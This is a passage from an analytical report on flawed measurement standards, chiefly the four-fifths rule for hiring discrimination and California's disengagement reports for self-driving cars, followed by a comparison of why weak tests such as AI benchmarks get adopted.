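The result also depends on which stage of hiring the employer measures. Suppose a résumé filter passes 50% of men and 30% of women, a ratio of 0.6. Interviewers then hire 10% of the remaining men and 16% of the remaining women. Overall, the employer hires 5% of men and 4.8% of women, a ratio of 0.96. Under the Guidelines, the agencies look at this "bottom line" first and usually don't ask about the filter if the overall result is acceptable. The filter may still have rejected many qualified women.

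### The case for a cheap screen

The agencies' main defence of the rule is that tests of statistical significance often miss real differences in small samples. If an employer hires six of ten men and three of ten women, the difference is not significant on a standard test, although men were hired at twice the rate. Significance tests have the opposite problem in very large samples. With 100,000 applicants in each group, the difference between selection rates of 60% and 59% is significant, but few regulators would think it worth a long investigation.

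A significance test shows whether chance could plausibly explain a difference, and the ratio shows how large the difference is. Investigators need both, and the Guidelines allow both. The agencies weaken their argument about small samples by also telling investigators to set the rule aside when the numbers are too small. The rule therefore helps most with moderate-sized samples, or when an investigator needs to screen many employers quickly.

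The rule's advantages for that job are that anyone with four numbers and a calculator can apply it and that an employer can check its own position without hiring a statistician. *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) describes the rule as intuitive and straightforward to calculate but finds many ambiguities in how it is defined and used. These ambiguities matter less if a low ratio only leads to more questions. An employer that fails the test can still point to small numbers, later hiring data or a validity study, and passing does not rule out a lawsuit.

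### From guideline to fairness metric

Computer scientists Michael Feldman, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues turned the rule into a formula for machine learning in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015), and software packages for checking algorithms soon included versions of it. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), Watkins, McKenna and Chen argue that researchers had mistaken one small part of discrimination law for the whole.

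Under their account of the law, a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. Someone first has to choose the right comparison population. To show that a fire service in Brooklyn hires too few women, for example, a lawyer might compare its staff with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City, and the choice can decide the case. Courts then generally give more weight to significance tests than to the four-fifths rule. Even a clear statistical difference doesn't settle the case, because the employer can defend the practice as necessary for the business, and the parties may then argue over whether a less discriminatory alternative would work.

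The 2015 formula also changed the rule by comparing a minority with the majority, whereas the Guidelines compare every group with the one that has the highest selection rate. If an employer selects 60% of minority applicants and 45% of majority applicants, the ratio under the Guidelines is 0.75, a sign of adverse impact against the majority. Under the formula, the ratio is 1.33, which passes. Some packages correct for this by accepting only ratios between 0.8 and 1.25.

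The packages' documentation often claimed far more than the Guidelines did. The documentation for Audit-AI, from the hiring-software company pymetrics, described the 0.8 ratio as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Aequitas, another package, applied the range of 0.8 to 1.25 to other statistics, including false positive rates, and its documentation said that anything within the range "will be deemed fair". The Guidelines cover only employment decisions, but a tutorial for IBM's AI Fairness 360 used the cut-off on data about medical spending, and mortgage software also used it.

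Watkins and colleagues counted more than 600,000 downloads of such packages by February 2022. That figure overstates the rule's spread, because about 392,000 of the downloads were of Microsoft's Fairlearn, which suggested no cut-off and which they praise for its caution. The three open-source packages that did recommend 0.8 had about 284,000 downloads, and one user can account for many of them. A footnote gives a more revealing example of how people who want a verdict look for a number and use one that is easy to find. A data scientist who found no cut-off in Fairlearn looked in AI Fairness 360, found 80% there, and used it.

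Vendors sometimes make equally strong claims. ASC, which sells employment tests, tells customers that AI "is governed by the Four-Fifths rule" and that American employers are legally required to follow it. The agencies rejected that interpretation in 1979.

The ratio is also a poor measure of fairness. An employer that picks applicants by lottery will have a ratio close to 1 over time, but it will reject good candidates for no reason. A valid test of a skill that one group has had less chance to learn may produce a ratio of 0.7. Whether that test is fair depends on how much the job requires the skill and whether the employer could teach it, which selection rates don't measure.

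Raghavan and Kim (2026) point to a further problem when developers use the legal tests as a target. A court applies the tests to past hiring decisions, while a developer who builds the same statistic into a model's training shapes future ones. Goodhart's law then applies. A developer whose model selects 60% of one group and 45% of another can pass the four-fifths rule by raising the second rate to 48%, or by lowering the first to 56%, which rejects more people and helps nobody. Raghavan and Kim argue that significance tests have some of the same limitations, so replacing one statistic with another wouldn't solve the problem.

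The EEOC applied the Guidelines to AI in *Assessing Adverse Impact in Software, Algorithms, and Artificial Intelligence*. The guidance covered résumé scanners, "job fit" scores and software that judges video interviews by facial expressions and speech patterns. It explained how to look for adverse impact but did not address whether these tools validly measure anything relevant to the job.

### New York City's impact ratio

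New York City requires the calculation for some AI tools. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores, classifies or recommends people for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

The auditor must report an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic category. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains that this ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group, as in the Guidelines. The city's rules also require ratios for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as black women, although the federal agencies had considered such ratios unnecessary.

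The law sets no pass mark, so an employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.4 must publish the figure but can keep using the tool under city law. The employer might then face a Title VII lawsuit in which the plaintiffs quote its own audit. The law relies on this kind of pressure, which also gives employers a good reason not to publish.

Many tools produce a score and leave the choice to a recruiter. For these tools, the rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large difference among the highest scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews the 100 highest scorers and 80 of them are men, men's chance of an interview is 8% and women's is 2%. The impact ratio for interviews is then 0.25, which the published audit does not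 show.

The city audit's biggest omission is validity. Under the federal Guidelines, a low ratio leads to the question of whether the test predicts or represents performance in the job. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, phrases this in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) as "does it actually measure what the job requires?" The city's audit stops at the ratio, so a video tool could rank applicants by something irrelevant to the job, such as the colour of their curtains, and still have a perfect impact ratio.

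The audit also leaves out age and disability, as do the federal Guidelines, although other federal laws prohibit both kinds of discrimination. The gap is serious for software that evaluates speech, since a stammer could lower an applicant's score. A simple ratio would be hard to calculate for disability, because many applicants don't disclose one and disabilities differ greatly in how they affect test performance.

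Auditors have much discretion over the rest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules let them decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list the reliability of the data and the range of groups covered among the problems they encountered. Their company sells software for these audits, so they stand to gain from more thorough requirements, but also from the law's success.

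### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues tested how the law worked for job seekers in *Null Compliance* (2024). They had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or just under 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used hiring software. Others may have used it and concluded that the law didn't apply, because the rules cover only tools that replace human judgment or substantially assist it. An employer can say that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, and outsiders can't easily check. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where a missing audit could mean that the employer either followed the law or broke it.

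Nearly all the audits the students found had impact ratios above 0.8. This could mean that the tools select men and women, and different racial groups, at similar rates. It could also mean that employers with worse results stopped using their tools or decided that the law didn't cover them. The published audits can't distinguish these explanations, so they are almost worthless as evidence about hiring software in general. They also suggest that 0.8 can act as an informal pass mark even where the law sets none.

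The New York State Comptroller later audited the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law. The December 2025 audit reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the agency's reviews.

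According to the Comptroller's summary, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the agency had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit. Applicants most need help in those cases, since someone who doesn't know that software rejected them is unlikely to complain. The result is strong evidence that the agency was missing problems, but it doesn't imply that half of all employers break the law, because the 32 companies weren't necessarily typical and "potential" violations may have innocent explanations.

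According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the agency promised to adopt most of the audit's 13 recommendations. Local Law 144 remains in force. Better enforcement should produce more published ratios, but employers still won't have to show that their tools choose better workers.

### The federal withdrawal

While the city was promising stricter enforcement, the federal government was abandoning disparate-impact liability, the legal theory behind the four-fifths rule. In April 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to eliminate such liability as far as possible. The EEOC then stopped investigations based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected to the agency's new enforcement plan, citing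 the growing use of AI tools with built-in biases.

On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Uniform Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The department said that the EEOC's guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination by making them liable for unequal outcomes regardless of intent. This is partly an argument about Goodhart's law, since an employer that fears a ratio of 0.75 could hire by race to raise it. Under the Guidelines, an employer can instead show that the test is valid, but a validity study takes time and money and may fail.

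The opinion repealed nothing and lacks the force of law. Employers can still be liable for disparate impact, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises. An employment lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* said that private plaintiffs could still sue and that the Guidelines remained in the federal regulations.

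Repeal has since come closer. In July the EEOC added rescission of the Guidelines to its regulatory agenda, which National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes as a statement of intent, not a change in the law. On 31 July the Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for hiring federal employees, removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* adds that federal agencies must still use professionally developed, job-related tests. In the latest known step, the EEOC sent its proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

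Rescission would not affect New York's impact ratio, which comes from city law, or stop software packages from recommending 0.8. But employers would lose the federal government's long-standing instructions for showing that a hiring test is valid.

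## Disengagement reports for self-driving cars

Companies testing self-driving cars in California filed disengagement reports for about a decade, and journalists used them every year to work out which company was ahead. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dropped the reports in April 2026 because it had come to see them as a poor measure of safety, whereas the federal case against the four-fifths rule is mainly legal.

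### What companies had to report

California legalised testing on public roads in 2012, and the DMV wrote the first rules two years later. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defines a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode because the car has detected a failure in its own technology or because safe operation requires the test driver to take "immediate manual control". For a test car with no driver, the term covers deactivations needed to protect the occupants or the public.

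Each company sent the DMV a yearly list of its disengagements. For each one, the list gave the type of road, the cause in plain language, and whether the driver or the technology had initiated it. The company also reported how many miles each car had driven in autonomous mode.

The rule set no passing score and didn't require anyone to calculate miles per disengagement. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) describes a modest use for the reports, which was to learn where the technology had difficulty and to start conversations with manufacturers about fixing it. The reports suited that purpose fairly well. If a company lists forty takeovers near roadworks, an official knows what to ask about, even if the total is unreliable.

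### The yearly ranking

Journalists divided the miles by the disengagements. VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* explained that, without federal rules, the reports offered "one of the few metrics" for comparing the leading companies. The Robot Report acknowledged that companies supplied the numbers themselves but still called them the best information available. Claims Journal (2020) wrote of a "pack of leaders" in the reports and noted that Tesla was missing from it.

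The campaign group Consumer Watchdog published the figures for 2016 side by side, and they already gave reasons for doubt. The last column below shows the figure usually used for ranking.

| Company | Autonomous miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 638 | 1 | 638 |
| Ford | 590 | 3 | 197 |
| Nissan | 4,099 | 28 | 146 |
| GM Cruise | 10,015 | 284 | 35 |
| Tesla | 550 | 182 | 3 |
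| Mercedes-Benz | 673 | 336 | 2 |
| Bosch | 981 | 1,442 | 0.7 |

BMW's score is more than 900 times Bosch's, but it is hard to believe that its cars were 900 times safer. BMW's figure also depends on a single disengagement, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 115 to about 25,000 miles per disengagement.

Companies differed in what they counted. The DMV had to ask eight of them, including Waymo, Cruise and Nissan, to clarify vague descriptions in their 2017 reports, according to Consumer Watchdog. A company could also decide afterward that a takeover hadn't been necessary. In 2025 the DMV proposed that companies report disengagements even if a later simulation showed the car would have been fine, which suggests some had been leaving these out.

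### Two equally safe fleets

Suppose two companies test identical cars on the same streets for 100,000 miles each. In each fleet, the software makes two mistakes that would have caused a crash if the test driver hadn't taken over. The first company tells its drivers to intervene only when they are sure something is wrong, and they take over 10 times. The second tells its drivers to intervene whenever they feel uneasy, and they take over 100 times. If both companies report every takeover, the first scores 10,000 miles per disengagement and the second scores 1,000.

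The software is equally good and neither fleet has crashed, but one company looks ten times better. That company may even be running the more dangerous test, because its drivers leave themselves less time to react. A company could climb the ranking by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over. There is no good evidence that any company did this, but a safety measure should not reward it.

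The choice of roads matters almost as much. Suppose a car disengages once every 20,000 miles on freeways and once every 1,000 miles in the city. If a company does 80% of its testing on freeways, the car would disengage 24 times in 100,000 miles, or once every 4,167 miles. If it does 80% in the city, the same car would disengage 81 times, or once every 1,235 miles. Claims Journal reported that Waymo, Zoox and Aurora tested in suburbs or on freeways as well as in San Francisco, and that Arizona and Florida attracted testing partly because they required no disclosure. A company could test its least reliable software in those states without affecting its disengagement rate in California.

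The count also gives trivial and serious events equal weight. In October 2021, a small rounding error shut down a Pony.ai test car's driving system, and the car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds. In a ranking, that shutdown counts the same as a nervous driver taking the wheel near a school.

Many companies complained about the measure. In a 2017 letter to the DMV, Apple agreed that the public needed clear safety data but said the disengagement rules didn't provide it. It proposed a metric based on what test drivers had prevented. Cruise and Waymo both called the reports misleading. Cruise nevertheless announced in a blog post that it had averaged 28,520 miles per disengagement in 2020, with none in the last three months.

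### Why nobody simply counted deaths

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove themselves on the road. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has a true death rate of *r* per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is about e^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, that chance has to fall to 5% when *r* is the human rate, which gives

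*n* = ln(20) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. Together, the companies testing in California drove 2.88 million miles in the year VentureBeat reported on. At that pace, they would have needed 95 years. The calculation assumes that nobody dies during the testing. Showing that the cars are clearly better than human drivers would take far longer.

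Testing for less serious events takes fewer miles because they are more common. Kalra and Paddock put the requirement at 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes reported to the police, again assuming that none occurs. Most companies in the table above did not reach even the lower figure.

Disengagements were common enough to count. A car that disengages once every 1,000 miles produces about 100 events in 100,000 miles, which is enough to estimate its rate to within about 20%. A regulator or journalist could therefore get a fairly precise number every year instead of waiting decades for a meaningful one, but that number measured how often the cars disengaged rather than how safe they were.

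### Cruise at the top of the table

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, improved from one disengagement every 35 miles in 2016 to one every 28,520 miles in 2020. For the year to November 2022, it reported nine disengagements in about 863,000 miles with a test driver aboard, or roughly one every 96,000 miles. Waymo averaged about one every 17,000 miles that year.

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved off and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the suspension followed claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash by pausing a video before it showed the dragging. Cruise never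 regained permission to drive without a human, and General Motors later gave up the robotaxi service.

Cruise's excellent score did not indicate how its cars would behave after a collision, because it came from tests in which a person was ready to take over. A single crash can't show that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than Waymo's or than human drivers, and in this one a human driver hit the pedestrian first. The suspension was also partly about Cruise's honesty, which no mileage figure measures.

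The reports were even less useful for driverless cars. If a car stops in the road because its software can't handle a situation, it can remain in autonomous mode, so there is no disengagement to report. The DMV began hearing of such stoppages in 2021 and 2022, and federal investigators opened an inquiry into Cruise's in December 2022, but companies didn't have to report them to the DMV. Companies with a deployment permit, which allows a commercial service, didn't have to file disengagement reports either. By September 2025, Waymo was making more than a million passenger trips a month in California under such a permit.

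### Comparing crashes with human drivers

Robotaxis now drive enough miles for a much better comparison. In a peer-reviewed 2025 article in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with estimates for human drivers on similar streets in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions.

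These results are far stronger evidence of safety than any disengagement rate, because they measure the harm people care about. They still have limits. The researchers work for the company whose cars they assessed, although outsiders can check much of the crash data in federal records. Human drivers often don't report minor crashes, so the human rate is partly an estimate. Serious crashes are so rare that the 85% figure depends on a handful of events. The 56.7 million miles driven are also only about a fifth of Kalra and Paddock's minimum for assessing death rates.

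The study also left out freeways, where Waymo carried few passengers at the time. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The agency called the cars an "imminent hazard" there (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then suspended freeway driving across the country, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A good record on city streets evidently doesn't establish how safe a car is on other roads.

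Crash counts without mileage or a human comparison are much less useful. The Assembly's paper reports 927 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in twelve months, but a legislator can't tell from this whether human drivers would have crashed more or less often over the same distance. A count also doesn't show who was at fault. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022. Some may have been the other driver's mistake, and others may have happened because the autonomous car braked for no good reason.

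Crash rates cannot be the basis for a new company's permit, because the company has no crash record and can acquire one only by exposing the public to its cars. Disengagements were supposed to avoid this problem.

### From stricter reports to none

The dispute over the reports began long before the DMV dropped them. Consumer Watchdog considered them critical to understanding the technology and expected a standard form to make companies easier to compare. The AAA motoring clubs asked the DMV to make the reporting more specific and consistent, according to an earlier *Final Statement of Reasons* from the California DMV. The Competitive Enterprise Institute argued in a 2017 coalition comment that disengagement reporting had nothing to do with safe operation and that the DMV needed new legislation to require it. According to the R Street Institute's *Skepticism of driverless car hype is warranted*,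 critics had dismissed the data collection as "garbage in, garbage out".

In 2024 a California bill, Assembly Bill 3061, would have required companies to report collisions and disengagements even after commercial deployment (California Legislature). The industry's trade association said the bill duplicated the DMV's own work and urged the governor to veto it (Heavy Duty Trucking), which he did.

The DMV initially moved in the same direction as the bill. Its formal proposal of 25 April 2025 kept the reports, made them monthly, and covered nearly all takeovers except planned ones. Companies would also have had to submit their disengagements when they applied to test without a driver.

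By the time comments closed in June, the DMV had received 80 written submissions. The industry was united against any expansion and argued that other measures were more directly connected to safety. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority wanted to keep disengagement rates alongside rates for crashes, injuries and stranded vehicles. Its *San Francisco County Transportation Authority Feedback on Proposed Regulations* (2025) also asked for mileage by area, type of road and time of day, which would have dealt with one of the main faults of the old rankings. The cycling group CalBike's *Comments on Draft Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2024) had welcomed the possibility that the reports would show when an encounter with a cyclist led to a disengagement.

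The DMV sided with the industry. Its revised draft of December 2025 removed the reports (Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*), and a second revision in January delayed the start of the new data requirements (California DMV's *DMV Opens Second 15-Day Public Comment Period* (2026)). The final rules followed on 28 April 2026.

The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules says that disengagements often happened for routine or precautionary reasons and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". This is a fair criticism of the rankings, but a slightly odd one of the old rule. Officials described that rule as covering any deactivation, a definition that came from their own 2025 proposal, but its text covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety.

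### What replaced them

Companies now report different events at different stages, under rules that the DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026):

- When testing with a driver, they report takeovers that respond to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or loss of performance that stops the system from driving reliably.
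- For driverless cars, they report "immobilizations", in which a car stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely.
- During testing, they report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour.
- For all cars, they report collisions in the federal format and the total number of miles driven.

The immobilisation reports fill an obvious gap, and mileage from commercial services makes it possible to calculate crash rates. But San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, found serious problems with the rest. Its *Revised Proposed Amendments to the California Code of Regulations* (2025) did not necessarily oppose replacing disengagement reports, but described the definition of a system failure as "entirely subjective" and perhaps worse than the old one. If a test driver took the wheel because the car was about to turn across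 a cyclist, the old rule clearly required a report. Under the new one, a company might argue that it need not report the event because the software made a bad decision but did not malfunction.

The agency also pointed out that almost no streets in San Francisco have speed limits of 35 miles per hour or more, so the city where the cars have driven most will produce hardly any braking reports. The DMV declined the agency's request for mileage by county and large city. Comparisons of two companies' system failures per mile therefore still won't account for how difficult each company's roads were.

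Even the immobilisation count could miss many long stops. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Most of those stops might not count under the new definition if the cars eventually drove on without a human driver.

The new rules also require at least 50,000 test miles before a company can move an ordinary car to the next stage. SFCTA replied that a fleet of 100 cars could cover this in 20 days and that Cruise's defects had appeared after millions of miles. Kalra and Paddock's method supports the objection, since a fleet that drives 50,000 miles without a crash could still have a true crash rate about 30 times the human rate. However, the DMV also requires companies to submit a safety case, a structured argument that their vehicles and operations are safe.

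### Why the DMV could change its mind

The DMV had created the reports by regulation, so it could abolish them the same way. If the governor had signed Assembly Bill 3061, a statute would have required companies to report disengagements, and the DMV would have needed the legislature to remove the requirement. Federal officials had that difficulty with MTOPS, the export-control measure, which they did not replace until 2006.

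The score was also easier to replace because so little depended on it. No company gained or lost a permit by crossing a particular number of miles per disengagement, so the DMV had no cut-off to convert and nobody lost a legal right. The journalists who used the ranking had no say in the rules. The DMV also had alternatives, because companies had been sending crash reports to federal regulators since 2021 and engineers had already defined system failures in an industry standard. The DMV was already rewriting its rules to deal with driverless cars and heavy trucks, so replacing one section took fairly little extra work.

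The DMV probably dropped the reports because of pressure from the companies. It had found them useful enough to expand in April 2025, but it abandoned them within eight months, after the industry objected. Officials also listed the removal among their steps to reduce the burden on companies. The companies were right about the measure's faults, but they would have had the same incentive to remove a good measure that embarrassed them.

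The DMV now collects mileage and collision data from commercial services as well as from tests, so it can evaluate the replacement in a way it never could with disengagements. In a few years, if enough companies reach the commercial stage, it could check whether those with fewer system failures in testing have fewer crashes per mile in commercial service.

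## Why weak tests were adopted: the seven cases compared

California could drop disengagement reports fairly easily because no company's permit depended on a particular score. The other six tests remain in use in some form, but institutions depend on them to very different degrees.

| Test | Construct claimed | What it measures | Source of appeal | Degree of adoption | Main validity problem | Outcome |
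|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Intelligence | How often judges take a machine for a person | Fame, an easy story | Helps settle forecasts; named in bills that failed | Rewards acting a part | Machines pass; little depends on it |
| Written exams | Expertise | Share of questions answered correctly | Cheap, and every rival has a score | Cited at launches and in official reports | Omit most of a professional's work; answers leak | Harder exams replace old ones |
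| Chatbot Arena | Overall quality | Which of two answers visitors prefer | A live ranking with no answer key | Cited in reports; settles prediction markets | Rewards style; developers publish their best variant | Now a company worth billions |
| METR's time horizon | Ability to do long work | Task length at which a model succeeds half the time | Familiar units and a clear trend | Cited in reports, forecasts and safety reviews | Tidy software tasks; few long ones | METR revised the tasks; still in use |
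| Computing-power thresholds | Dangerous capability | Computation used in training | Known before training, hard to dispute | Written into law | Newer methods get more from less computation | EU figure unchanged by spring 2026 |
| Four-fifths rule | Fairness | Ratio of two selection rates | Simple arithmetic | Federal guideline; New York requires the ratio | Ignores sample size and relevance to the job | Federal repeal under way; city rule remains |
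| Disengagement reports | Safety | How often a car leaves autonomous mode | The only public figures | Required disclosure | Drivers and roads differ between companies | California dropped them in 2026 |

Weak tests may have been adopted for five reasons: their fame, a single number that allows ranking, convenience for officials, the lack of anything better, and the interests of those who score well. Several can apply at once, but none fits all seven cases.

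### Fame and press coverage

Fame was not the main reason these tests were adopted. The Turing test is the most famous of the seven, but Congress left it out of the definition of AI that became law, and few decisions depend on it. The two measures most firmly established in official rules were obscure when officials chose them. The 80% cut-off came from a panel of professionals in California in 1971, and few people outside computing had heard of a FLOP before governments began to regulate models by FLOP count.

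In the disengagement case, press coverage came after adoption. Journalists ranked the companies because the state was already collecting the figures.

Fame matters more where nobody has to approve a test's use, as when a politician mentions Humanity's Last Exam or METR's graph in a speech. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that the media reward frightening findings about what a model can do, and that a model that does something frightening 1% of the time makes almost as good a headline as one that does it half the time. This is one commentator's opinion, but it fits the newsletter that treated the upper limit of METR's error range as a sign of a model's power.

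The evidence is better for a narrower kind of fame, the reputation of a test's authors among other researchers. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied 31 benchmarks from the two years after ChatGPT's launch, each on one of three safety problems: models inventing facts, users getting models to bypass their safety training, and attackers hiding instructions in text that a model reads. The researchers measured adoption mainly by citations per day, excluding self-citations, and compared this with the benchmark authors' prominence, their institutions and the quality of their code.

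The h-index of a benchmark paper's most prominent author, a score that rises with the number of well-cited papers a researcher has written, correlated 0.71 with the paper's citation rate. It therefore accounts for about half of the variance in the benchmarks' citation ranks (0.71 squared). Papers with code that ran were also cited more than papers with no accessible code, but standard measures of code quality showed no significant correlation with citations.

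These results don't prove that researchers choose benchmarks because prominent people made them. Prominent researchers may design better tests, and a paper can cite a benchmark without using it. The lack of a link with code quality is also weak evidence. Only 27 of the benchmarks had public code, so a correlation had to reach nearly 0.4 to be statistically significant, and the study could easily have missed a moderate one. More importantly, good code doesn't make a benchmark valid, because a well-written program can still score a badly chosen set of questions.

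### Numbers that officials can defend

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that numbers appeal to people whose position is weak. The US Army Corps of Engineers, one of his cases, developed elaborate cost-benefit calculations for its dams and waterways as railways, electricity companies and rival agencies challenged its decisions. Experts whom everyone trusts can rely on their judgment, but officials who expect a challenge prefer a rule that seems to leave no room for favouritism, even if their judgment would be more accurate.

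Computing-power thresholds fit this theory well. A company could argue for months about whether its model has "high-impact capabilities", but it would have much less room to dispute a calculation of the computing power used to train it. There is little sign that the European Commission has used its authority to designate smaller models based on their abilities and reach, though that may be because the authority is fairly new.

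The theory fits the other official measures less well. The panel behind the four-fifths rule wanted arithmetic that enforcement staff could follow, a motive closer to convenience than to distrust. California's DMV never set a pass mark for disengagements, and it now asks companies for a safety case that its own staff must judge.

In a 1998 article, the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens called the process of turning different things into amounts of one thing commensuration. Prices are an everyday example. A common unit lets people compare things they know little about, but it discards whatever the unit doesn't capture. MMLU combines scores on virology and law, and a tally of disengagements counts false alarms and near-crashes alike. The DMV's reports described each event separately, but journalists turned them into a league table.

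League tables attract people who would never read the reports behind them, which helps explain the popularity of exams, Arena, the time horizon and disengagement rates. It doesn't explain the popularity of the Turing test, the four-fifths rule or computing-power thresholds, which mainly sort things into two groups rather than rank them. Nearly all benchmarks produce a single number, so the appeal of a single number can't explain why some benchmarks spread and others don't.

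### Why a few benchmarks crowd out the rest

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision, using data from Papers With Code, a website that listed AI results. Only 1,935 (51%) had results from three or more dates. The most popular 10% of datasets in language processing, and 5% in computer vision, appeared in as many papers as all the others in their field combined. The website didn't list every result, so some benchmarks that seem neglected may have had more users than it showed. The figures also don't measure quality, so many of the neglected benchmarks may have deserved neglect.

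Economists have a theory of how such concentration can arise even when the winner isn't the best. In 1985 Paul David used the example of the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout because offices had those machines, and offices bought the machines because typists knew the layout. In 1989 W. Brian Arthur published a mathematical model of the idea, in which a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, an effect economists call increasing returns.

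Benchmarks plainly have this property. A score of 70% means little by itself, but it means much more if fifty other models have taken the same test. In a simple version of Arthur's model, a laboratory gets a benefit of *a* + *rn*<sub>A</sub> from test A and *b* + *rn*<sub>B</sub> from test B. Here *a* and *b* are the values of the tests to that laboratory, *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of earlier users, and *r* is the value of each earlier user. The laboratory chooses A if

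*n*<sub>A</sub> − *n*<sub>B</sub> > (*b* − *a*) / *r*.

Suppose half of all laboratories value test A at 6 and test B at 4, the other half value them the other way round, and each earlier user adds 0.1 to a test's value. Once A is more than 20 users ahead, even the laboratories that prefer B choose A, so its lead can only grow. Which test gains that lead first may depend on who happened to publish early. If A's lead reaches 100, a laboratory will switch only to a test that it values at least 10 points more than A before counting users.

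*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes similar accidents in AI research. Developers often introduce a benchmark together with a new model. If the model becomes popular, other researchers cite the benchmark too, whether or not its makers meant it to become a standard. A famous test picture in image processing came from a 1972 issue of *Playboy*, reportedly because somebody walked in with the magazine when a picture was needed. Later researchers have to report results on the dominant tests to get published, even when a more specialised test would suit their work better. Methods that do badly on the dominant tests are then used less, so early choices restrict later ones, a pattern called path dependence.

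The review, by staff of the European Commission's research service, covers about 100 publications but includes only those whose main purpose was to criticise benchmarks. So it is a good guide to what can go wrong, but not to how often.

Lock-in is also harder to prove than the keyboard story suggests. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that the evidence for a faster rival to QWERTY was weak. If nothing better was available, sticking with QWERTY was no mistake. By that standard, the clearest case of lock-in in the history of computing thresholds is MTOPS, the old export-control measure, which officials kept for more than five years after government auditors called it outdated.

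MMLU became much easier to replace once the leading models' scores bunched together. The habit of giving models exams was more durable, and several of the best-known replacements were also sets of questions with known answers.

### A benchmark that depends on one company's software

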